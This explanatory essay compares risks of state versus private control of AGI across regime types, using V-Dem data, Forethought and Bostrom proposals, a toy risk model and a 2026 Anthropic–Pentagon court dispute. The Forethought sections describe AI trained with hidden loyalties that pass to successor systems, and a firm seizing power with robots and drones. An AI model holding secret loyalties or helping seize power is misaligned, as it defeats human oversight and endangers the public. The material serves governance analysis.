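# How regime type changes whether state or private control of AGI is riskier

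## What is being compared, and which kinds of regime are there?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it. People who worry about AGI argue over who should control it, usually a government or the private company that built it. They often assume, without saying so, that the country is a liberal democracy, where elections are free and courts, a legislature and a body of rights constrain the executive. In such a country, the government and the company are separate, and a judge can keep them separate. This is false or only partly true for most of the world's people, including those in China, whose AI industry is the closest rival to the American one.

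### Control and ownership

State control means a government decides how to train the system, who may use it and for what, regardless of who legally owns it. Private control means a firm makes those decisions and can refuse the government in at least some important cases.

The clause about refusal matters a lot. Suppose a company's founders own all of it and choose its products, but the company could not refuse an order from the ruler. It makes its own decisions until the ruler wants something, and the main worry is what happens then. Ownership records don't show whether a company could refuse.

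Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism*, a study of regimes between democracy and dictatorship, describes how governments can take control from private owners. After Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who owned Russia's largest oil company, started giving money to the opposition in 2003, the state imprisoned him for alleged tax offences and took the company's assets and shares. A ruling party can also act less openly, leaving owners in place and controlling private newspapers and broadcasters through proxies and patronage, without closing any of them or changing their legal status. A state can also own something without controlling it. For example, a ministry could own an AI system but depend so heavily on a contractor's engineers that the contractor in effect decides what the system does.

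### What "riskier" means

The main risk at issue is that whoever controls the AGI uses it to seize power, repress people or entrench themselves. This can happen even if the AGI does exactly what its controller wants.

Loss of human control is a separate risk, in which the AI pursues goals that conflict with what its makers intended and nobody can correct it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field from the French Center for AI Safety, calls this misalignment and distinguishes it from misuse, where people deploy AI to do harm. It classes the concentration of power as a third category, systemic risk, because it can come about without anyone intending it. The distinction between misuse and systemic risk is less useful for comparing who controls AGI, since a president who orders a purge with AI ends up with the same power as one who slowly finds that nobody can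 oppose him any longer.

Risks differ in severity as well as cause. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. They count both extinction and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, which is why entrenchment matters so much. Dictatorships have so far ended through defeat, revolt, reform or the dictator's death, but an AGI that could do the work of police, soldiers and officials might prevent several of those endings.

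The choice of controller can also affect the chance of losing control of the AI. Grey and Segerie list competitive races and corporate indifference among the things that raise every kind of risk. Races push developers to deploy before they have tested enough, and indifferent companies accept known dangers for profit. A government in an arms race has the first problem, and a firm in a crowded market may have both. Splitting AGI among many rival firms would make it harder for any one of them to seize power but could easily make the race worse, so showing which controller is less likely to seize power does not show which is less likely to lose control of the AI.

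### Four classes of regime

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, gathers ratings of political institutions from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses those ratings to sort nearly every country into one of four classes.

A country counts as a democracy if it scores above 2 on 0-to-4 scales for multiparty elections and for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index combines 41 indicators, covering areas such as voting rights, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of it is a weighted average of its components and half is their product, so a free press only partly makes up for rigged elections. A democracy counts as liberal if it scores above 3 for women's access to justice, men's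 access to justice and transparent law enforcement, and above 0.8 on an index of legislative and judicial constraints and civil liberties. An autocracy is electoral if it scores above 1 for multiparty elections to both the executive and the legislature, and closed otherwise.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the latest counts, for the end of 2025.

| Class | What it takes | Countries | People | Examples |
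|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus effective courts, legislature and civil liberties | 31 | 0.6 billion (7%) | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections, weaker constraints on the executive | 56 | 1.6 billion (19%) | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 3.8 billion (46%) | Russia, India, Hungary, Singapore |
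| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 2.3 billion (28%) | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

The number of liberal democracies peaked at 45 in 2009, and they are now the rarest of the four regime types. Closed autocracies rose from 22 to 35 between 2019 and 2025. The usual argument about AGI depends on the distinction between liberal and electoral democracy, because that distinction tracks whether courts and a legislature can stop the executive. By this measure, one person in fourteen lives in the liberal democracy that the argument is based on, and the United States has not qualified as one since 2025.

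These figures are uncertain because any cut-off on a continuous scale is arbitrary, as Lührmann and colleagues say, and experts disagree about the countries near it. Thirteen of the democracies are close enough to the cut-off that they could be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies could be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the project's main democracy indices but not this typology. The uncertainty doesn't affect China or Japan, but it does affect Indonesia and Mexico, which V-Dem classifies as autocracies while noting that they might be democracies.

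### Regimes in between

Political scientists were writing in the 1990s about hybrid regimes, which mix features of democracy and dictatorship. In 2002 Levitsky and Way named one kind "competitive authoritarianism", a civilian regime in which competition is "real but unfair". Elections are the accepted way to gain power, and opposition parties compete seriously and sometimes win, but those in office abuse the state heavily enough to skew the contest. Such a regime fails at least one of three tests of democracy: free elections, broad protection of civil liberties, and a reasonably level playing field.

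That last test is Levitsky and Way's addition to the usual definitions, and it is the one that concerns companies. A government can tilt the playing field between elections, in ways an election observer would miss, by steering money and airtime to its own side. Ties between officials and businesses are one of the main ways to do this. In a hybrid regime, influence over large firms often helps the rulers stay in office, which gives them a motive to seek influence over an AI company well before anyone raises national security concerns.

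Lührmann and colleagues built their class of electoral autocracy partly on this work, but the two categories don't coincide. Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, counted 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019. They left out Russia because they judged that it had become fully authoritarian, meaning the opposition had no viable legal route to executive power. V-Dem still codes Russia as an electoral autocracy because it holds multiparty elections. Levitsky and Way's list also included Botswana, Kenya and Bolivia, all of which V-Dem classed as democracies in 2025. Some of that difference may reflect real change over six years, but some comes from Levitsky and Way's stricter test for democracy. They gave Botswana as an example of a country that counted votes fairly cleanly after an unfair campaign.

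For the question of AGI, Levitsky and Way's dividing line, which splits V-Dem's largest class, is the better one to use. A hybrid regime holds contested elections but tilts them heavily in favour of those in power. An autocracy is a regime whose rulers cannot be removed by a free election, whether they are one person, a party, a family or the army. By these definitions, Russia is an autocracy and Hungary under Viktor Orbán was a hybrid regime. Orbán's government packed the constitutional court and co-opted much of the private media, and V-Dem coded the country as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. Yet Orbán lost an election in April 2026 and left office, according to the editor's note to Levitsky and Way (2026), *新式竞争性威权政体*, a Chinese translation of the 2020 essay. A firm that resists a hybrid government therefore has much more reason to hope to outlast it than a firm in Russia does.

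### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The American ones are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 onwards.

China's developers are mostly private too. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a few start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, credits these private firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI, but it also describes a growing state role: an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, vouchers for subsidised computing power, a national network that pools data centres, and state-backed laboratories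 in cities such as Shanghai. Comparing the two industries by ownership alone may therefore make them look more alike than they are.

The American and Chinese AI industries also differ in structure. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. If each government wanted control of frontier AI, Washington would have to deal with only a few companies and Beijing with many, though any one of the Chinese companies is easier to replace.

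The gap between the United States and China depends on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI put China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, using data to about the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most recent estimate, six to seven months. It suggests that the true lead is about two months longer, because Epoch dates models by public release and American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release. That correction is a personal judgement, though a reasonable one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives a figure of nine months, but as a projection of what the gap may become.

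China's gap with the US looks smaller when measured as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives around 3% and calls it the lowest on record. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months. The percentage is how much worse the best Chinese model scores today, while the lag is how long ago an American model scored as well. When models improve quickly, a small difference in score can take months to make up.

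China's lag may not be stable either. According to ChinaTalk, American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, and China would trail by 13 or 14 months if it could not learn from American models, for instance by training on their outputs. Nobody knows how large the gap would be near AGI. But if it stayed close to today's, a company under a closed autocracy would have comparable capability within about a year of the first American lab, and who controls that company would become a practical question.

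Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their best systems as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. After release, neither the company nor the Communist Party controls who uses the model. They still control what to train next and whether to publish it, and a firm or government close to AGI would have strong reasons to stop publishing.

### Three features that separate regimes

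V-Dem's classes describe how a government relates to its citizens. Three features of a regime are most directly relevant to the narrower question of how the government relates to an AI company.

One way regimes differ is in whether a firm can refuse a government demand. The law may allow the firm to refuse, but the firm must also be able to survive the consequences. Khodorkovsky's case shows how a tax prosecution can punish an owner for something that was never a crime. The closest measures of this are V-Dem's scores for access to justice and transparent law enforcement, which are among the criteria that separate liberal democracies from other regimes.

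Another question is whether a court, a legislature, an opposition with a chance of winning, or rivals inside the ruling group can restrain the government. This matters most when the firm has already given way or the state owned the system from the start. The strength of these restraints also varies a good deal within V-Dem's classes, for example between Hungary and Russia.

The remaining feature is whether a firm can leave the country, which V-Dem does not measure. An AI company consists of people, chips, data centres and a set of trained parameters that fits on a few disks, and some of these are easier to move across a border than others. RAND reports that Chinese AI firms, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, have built data centres from Mexico to Malaysia. A company that has its computers in Malaysia but its founders and engineers in Hangzhou has moved little besides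 hardware.

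## When does it matter whether a state or a firm holds AGI?

Some arguments about who should control AGI apply equally to the United States, China and Russia. Others fail in countries where a company cannot refuse its government, or where nothing can stop the government from abusing the AGI it takes over.

### The case for governments and the case for companies

Much of the debate starts from a scenario in which the first AGI gives its owner an enormous lead over everyone else. Forethought, an institute that researches AI strategy, describes a clear version in its work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever runs the first AGI project decides whose instructions the system follows. If the AGI then quickly improves itself until it is far more capable than any human, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and prevent rivals from catching up. It would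 then effectively be a world government. Forethought admits that this is speculative but thinks nobody can rule it out.

According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in that position. Its government has far more force, can watch the company, and can take it over once it looks too powerful. No higher domestic authority can stop a government's own project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access to the AGI, but they might not notice in time or dare to try.

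Forethought nevertheless prefers a government-led project to a private one. If a company's AGI obeys the chief executive, that person could become a dictator. If it obeys the board and shareholders, the chief executive might outwit or ignore them once the AGI exists. Even if they kept control, a few large shareholders would be governing the world. Nobody designed company boards to govern political power, whereas democracies have some experience of doing so. Forethought also expects the government to step in eventually, so a private project would probably become a state project anyway, set up in a hurry and without foreign partners. It would prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democracies, whose members could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. Forethought holds these views weakly and presents them only as implications of taking the world-government scenario seriously.

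The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers companies to a state project. In his model, one or more companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The home government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks this would make an extreme concentration of power less likely, because the company and the government would each have something like a veto, while a state project would need only the government's approval.

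Bostrom also argues that shareholding is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Even if every American had an equal say in the project, influence worldwide would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. He puts the figure for share ownership worldwide at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is weaker for control than for profit because, in his own example, founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each, and control would then be far more concentrated than ownership.

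*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares having one project with having several. The comparison bears on the choice between state and private control because a single project would probably work very closely with the American government. Merging the projects would end the race between Western companies, though regulation could also slow that race. Pooling their chips might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But the merger might instead provoke China into merging its own projects and speeding up. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help in defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks sooner.

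Merging Western AGI projects into one would more clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and the public would probably get less access to advanced AI. The government could write checks on power into the project's rules, but it could also remove them later, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to customers or go out of business. Because of this concentration of power, Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but Forethought stresses how uncertain this is.

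### Three things that make a seizure of power easier

Presidents, generals and company executives might all try to seize power with AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) identifies three risk factors that would help them, all of which require AI much more capable than today's.

Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom might refuse an order. AI systems that replaced those people could be loyal to a single person. A head of state could demand such loyalty openly, for instance by insisting that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as human soldiers are supposed to.

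A developer could also give an AI a hidden loyalty, training it to appear to serve the army or the public while secretly serving the developer. Because AI increasingly helps build AI, one compromised system could pass this loyalty on to its successors, eventually including military systems that nobody had tampered with directly. Forethought thinks company executives are the people most likely to create hidden loyalties.

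Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would make them much better than anyone else at hacking, planning and designing weapons. Executives would have this access by default because their companies build the systems, while a head of state would have to demand it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the report's three authors, compares how a company and a president could carry out a coup. A company has to keep its plan secret, and someone might run a new test on an old model years later and discover its hidden loyalty. A president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for every step. Davidson sees considerations on both sides and does not say which route is more likely. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He thinks the risk is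 very large in China and Russia, because their rulers have already completed at least half of the steps a president would need to take.

### Where the arguments need a constrained government

Forethought's claim that a government can seize a company is stronger for autocracies, where no court will get in the way. But the seizure is only reassuring if the government is a safer owner than the company. Voters, judges and legislators might make a democratic government safer, whereas seizure in an autocracy gives the AGI to a ruler whom nobody can remove. That ruler then has a chance to form a world government, which the company could not have done. Forethought prefers a state-led project but wants democracies in charge of it, and is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power even over a shared project.

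The argument for having several AGI projects partly holds in autocracies. Competition can bring cheap AI to the public under any regime, and China's many developers already give away strong open-weight models. However, several projects spread power only if they can act independently, which companies that all obey the same ruler cannot do. This is a concern in the United States too. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a handful of companies might have little bargaining power if the executive demanded AI without safeguards.

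Bostrom's model depends most on a constrained government, because a company has no veto if the ruler can seize it. The main protection he relies on is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property. Foreign shareholders can invoke it in American courts. He trusts it more than a treaty, since Congress can override a treaty with a later law. In 1946 the United States cut Britain off from the nuclear technology they had developed together, despite a wartime agreement to keep cooperating. Bostrom admits that property rights have failed too, for example when Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses during their wartime internment, but he regards such cases as rare.

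Bostrom calls the model geographically neutral, meaning that any capable country could host it. That seems wrong for autocracies. A ruler who controls the courts cannot credibly promise to leave a company alone, because nobody could hold him to it. A few of Bostrom's other protections would not need independent courts at home. The company could put data centres abroad, or build them to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending a coded signal. But a ruler would have good reason to forbid both, and could do so.

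Forethought says that the danger of a coup exists under any political system, but that its analysis of remedies is specific to democracies. Its recommendations include contract terms that the government cannot change on its own, legislative oversight, and military AI from several independent suppliers, all of which require someone outside the executive who can insist on them.

### A simple model of who decides

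A small model can show how these assumptions affect the choice between state and private control. It was made for this comparison and does not come from the works above. Its numbers are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

Let S be the chance of a disastrous abuse of power if the state decides what the AGI does, and F the chance if the firm decides. The state capture probability, k, is the chance that a government can take effective control of a firm's AI when it wants to. The model assumes that the government always wants to, so k is also the chance that the state ends up deciding when a firm is nominally in control. The firm capture probability, j, is the chance that a firm or its owner directs an AI system that the state nominally controls. This could happen if the state depends on a contractor's engineers, the developer has built a hidden loyalty into the system, or the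 owner has leverage over the ruler.

Under nominal private control, the firm decides with probability 1 − k and the state with probability k:

Private risk = (1 − k)F + kS

Under nominal state control, the state decides with probability 1 − j and the firm with probability j:

State risk = (1 − j)S + jF

Subtracting the first from the second and collecting the terms in S and F gives:

State risk − private risk = (1 − j − k)S − (1 − j − k)F = (1 − k − j)(S − F)

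A positive result means that state control is riskier. S − F measures how much more dangerous the state is than the firm. The other factor, 1 − k − j, measures how much the formal arrangement affects who actually makes the decisions. If k and j are both zero, the formal holder always makes them. If k and j add up to 1, the arrangement has no effect, and the risk is the same whoever is nominally in charge. They could add up to more than 1 in a country where the state easily takes over private AI but contractors run the state's own systems. Giving AGI to the state would then make a firm more likely to make the decisions.

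Most of the debate is about S and F, but k can matter just as much where a regime is unconstrained, as three cases show. For simplicity, j is zero in all three.

| Case | S | F | k | Private risk | State risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.05 | −0.024 |
| Eroding democracy | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.25 | +0.075 |
| Single-party autocracy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 | +0.03 |

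In the liberal democracy, state control is slightly safer, because courts and elections restrain the government more than anything restrains the firm. This result is the least certain of the three. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that a state project would concentrate power more than a regulated company might swap S and F, which would change the difference to +0.024.

Whether a state or a firm holds AGI matters most in the eroding democracy, even though the state is more dangerous in the autocracy. Private control cuts the risk by 30% in the eroding democracy, from 0.25 to 0.175, but by only 6% in the autocracy. The eroding democracy's government has become dangerous, but firms can still refuse it half the time. The gap between S and F is larger in the autocracy (0.30 versus 0.15), but the autocrat can make a private firm comply nine times out of ten, so private ownership removes little of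 the danger.

This depends on the autocrat having very strong control over private firms. If k in the autocracy were below 0.75, meaning that firms could resist the autocrat more than one time in four, the choice between state and private control would matter more there than in the eroding democracy. Evidence about real companies can help to show whether they can resist that often.

The regime also matters more than the owner in these examples. Private control in the autocracy has a risk of 0.47, nearly twice that of state control in the eroding democracy. This result follows from the invented values of S and k, but Davidson's ranking of China and Russia above the United States is consistent with it.

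### Where the model could mislead

A state that seizes AGI from a firm could be much more dangerous than one that had it from the start, but the model assumes no added danger. A government that moves late may be in a hurry and have no rules ready for the AGI it seizes. An ambitious ruler is also more likely both to seize a company and to abuse it afterwards.

If a seizure adds an extra risk c, private risk rises by kc, and the difference, with j still at zero, becomes (1 − k)(S − F) − kc. Private control stops being safer once c passes about 0.03 in the autocracy, compared with 0.15 in the eroding democracy. So even a small extra risk undoes the case for private control in the autocracy, where seizure is most likely. But c may be small in an autocracy that tightly controls its companies, because a ruler who already directs a firm day to day doesn't need to take it over suddenly.

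The company might also fight back. Forethought imagines one that has replaced its staff with AI and built a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive responds by having the robots build small drones, attacking key officials and declaring himself head of state. This scenario suggests that k is not fixed. A government that could easily take over an AI company today might fail once the company had AGI, and a slow, law-abiding government would be the most likely to wait too long.

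Another weakness of the model is its assumption that the owner and the ruler want different things. An owner who shares the ruler's aims, or owes the ruler his fortune, will do much of what the ruler wants without being ordered to, which brings F close to S. If F in the autocracy were 0.45 instead of 0.20, the difference would shrink from 0.03 to 0.005. Setting j at zero also leaves out the opposite case, where the owner steers the ruler. With j at 0.3, the difference in the eroding democracy falls from 0.075 to 0.03, because state control would then often mean control by the same firm.

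The model also treats a disaster as equally severe whoever causes it. This has some justification, since one person ends up in charge whether a chief executive or a president becomes dictator. But a firm's abuse might be easier to reverse while a separate state still exists. Multiplying S and F by the harm done in each case would allow for that. If abuse by the state were twice as harmful as abuse by the firm, the result for the liberal democracy would change sign, from −0.024 to +0.016, in units of the firm's harm.

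The harm from a seizure of power also depends on the country. Davidson told AXRP that a permanent dictatorship in a weak country would be terrible for its people but might have little effect on the world's long-term future. A coup in a country at the frontier of AI could let the coup's leaders dominate the rest of the world. A difference of 0.03 in China could therefore matter more to the world than a difference of 0.075 in a small eroding democracy with no frontier lab.

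## Can an AI firm in a liberal democracy refuse its government?

The state capture probability, k, should be lowest where courts are independent and the government obeys them. The best evidence comes from the United States and Britain. V-Dem does not class either as a liberal democracy, but firms in both can still sue the government and win. Neither country imposes a general duty to assist the intelligence services, as China does, but both have narrower laws on compelled assistance, which legally require a private firm to use its data, products or staff to help the government.

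### The powers a government could use

| Power | What it can require of a firm | Who decides | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders | The president, or an official acting for him | Ordinary federal courts, usually afterwards |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US, 2008) | Hand over the communications of foreigners abroad | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence | A special surveillance court that sits mostly in secret |
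| All Writs Act (US, 1789) | Give technical help in carrying out a court order, such as a search warrant | A federal judge, at the government's request | Higher courts |
| Technical capability notice (UK, 2016) | Maintain a means of access to data, which can include removing encryption | The Home Secretary | A judicial commissioner beforehand, and a tribunal afterwards |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting a government commandeer an AI model. A company that wilfully refuses a valid order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison for those responsible, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. It is much less clear whether the Act could make a company remove the restrictions on its model, and the courts have not settled the question. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't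 accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A lab could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted model and that its usage policy is one of its terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract.

Section 702 covers companies that carry or store people's messages, which probably include a company that runs a chatbot. The surveillance court approves the government's general procedures once a year, but not its individual targets. A company can challenge an order in that court. Yahoo did so under a predecessor law in 2007 and lost, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Congress grants the power only for fixed periods, and its 2024 renewal ran until April 2026. Collection after that date rests either on further legislation or on a transitional rule that keeps existing orders in force until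 the court's yearly approval expires. Section 702 can give the government what people type into an AI system, but it doesn't let the government decide how to train the system or what the system will do.

The best-known refusal by a technology company involved an order under the All Writs Act. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never let judges make a company weaken its own product. The day before the hearing, the FBI said somebody else had shown it a possible way into the phone, and the government soon dropped the case. A judge in Brooklyn had turned down a similar request, but no appeals court ruled on either. It therefore remains unclear whether a judge can make a company write new code it objects to, which an order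 to retrain an AI model might require.

Britain can use a technical capability notice to make a company prepare access before any particular investigation begins, and the company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly used one to demand that Apple provide access to encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers and appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a new notice, limited to British users' data. Apple could avoid building a back door only by offering British customers a weaker product, and much of its leverage seems to have come from the American government.

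None of these powers lets a president simply take over a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Truman obeyed the Court and returned the mills at once, even though the country was at war and the workers then went on strike for 53 days. But the owners won because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, and it could authorise the seizure of an AI lab. The lab might then be able to contest little except its compensation.

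### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, fought openly over who decides how the military may use a model. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, used special versions named Claude Gov. Anthropic's policy for these versions allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat the prohibitions as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility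 clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

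On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because together they would treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

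Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some agencies. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Both men issued these orders on social media.

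The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote in a four-page memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two laws, which split the case between two courts. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the military's national security systems, while section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to procurement across the government. Challenges to designations under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026). Anthropic could challenge the section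 3252 designation and the two social media orders before a trial judge in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In a passage AP (2026) quoted, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she also refused the government's request for a short pause before the judgment took effect.

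Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and claimed instead that it could no longer trust the company. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the military and its cloud providers test every new version first.

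Lin also found two violations of the Constitution. The government had punished Anthropic for public criticism that the First Amendment protects, and it had given the company neither the notice nor the chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. She cited as evidence of the motive the officials' own posts, their timing and Michael's continued negotiations with a company he had just called hostile. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

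Anthropic lost one claim that matters for AGI, which was that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic relied on *Youngstown*, but Lin found that it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. She did cite *Youngstown* to support her own power to stop agencies from carrying out the order. Her ruling also didn't require anyone to buy Claude, since she accepted that the department may choose its own supplier.

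The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist* (2026) quotes its order, which weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

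The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person", rather than an adversary, may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that manipulation needs no bad motive. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He accepted Lin's finding of no hostile intent as reasonable, but it didn't matter under section 4713. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates and on past refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

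The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the wording of the laws does not explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of anything the company had said, and noted that the department had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy. It also thought a chance to object afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. Lin's conclusion about motive seems more convincing for the measures she reviewed, since Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in the orders themselves. It is less obvious for the narrower section 4713 designation, because a department that wanted "all lawful uses" and couldn't get it had a reason to remove Claude whatever Anthropic said in public.

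Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute and so should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. On this reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could be a supply chain risk, according to the National Law Review's analysis.

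The judges did not divide simply by party. President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority. The first President Bush appointed Henderson.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Unless that court or the Supreme Court changes the result, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work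 for it. Lin's judgment, which concerns the other designation and the wider bans, is separate.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that elected officials should set military policy. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes laws that limit what he may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, military policy would depend partly on executives' opinions, and another company might prohibit things that most citizens want the army to do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

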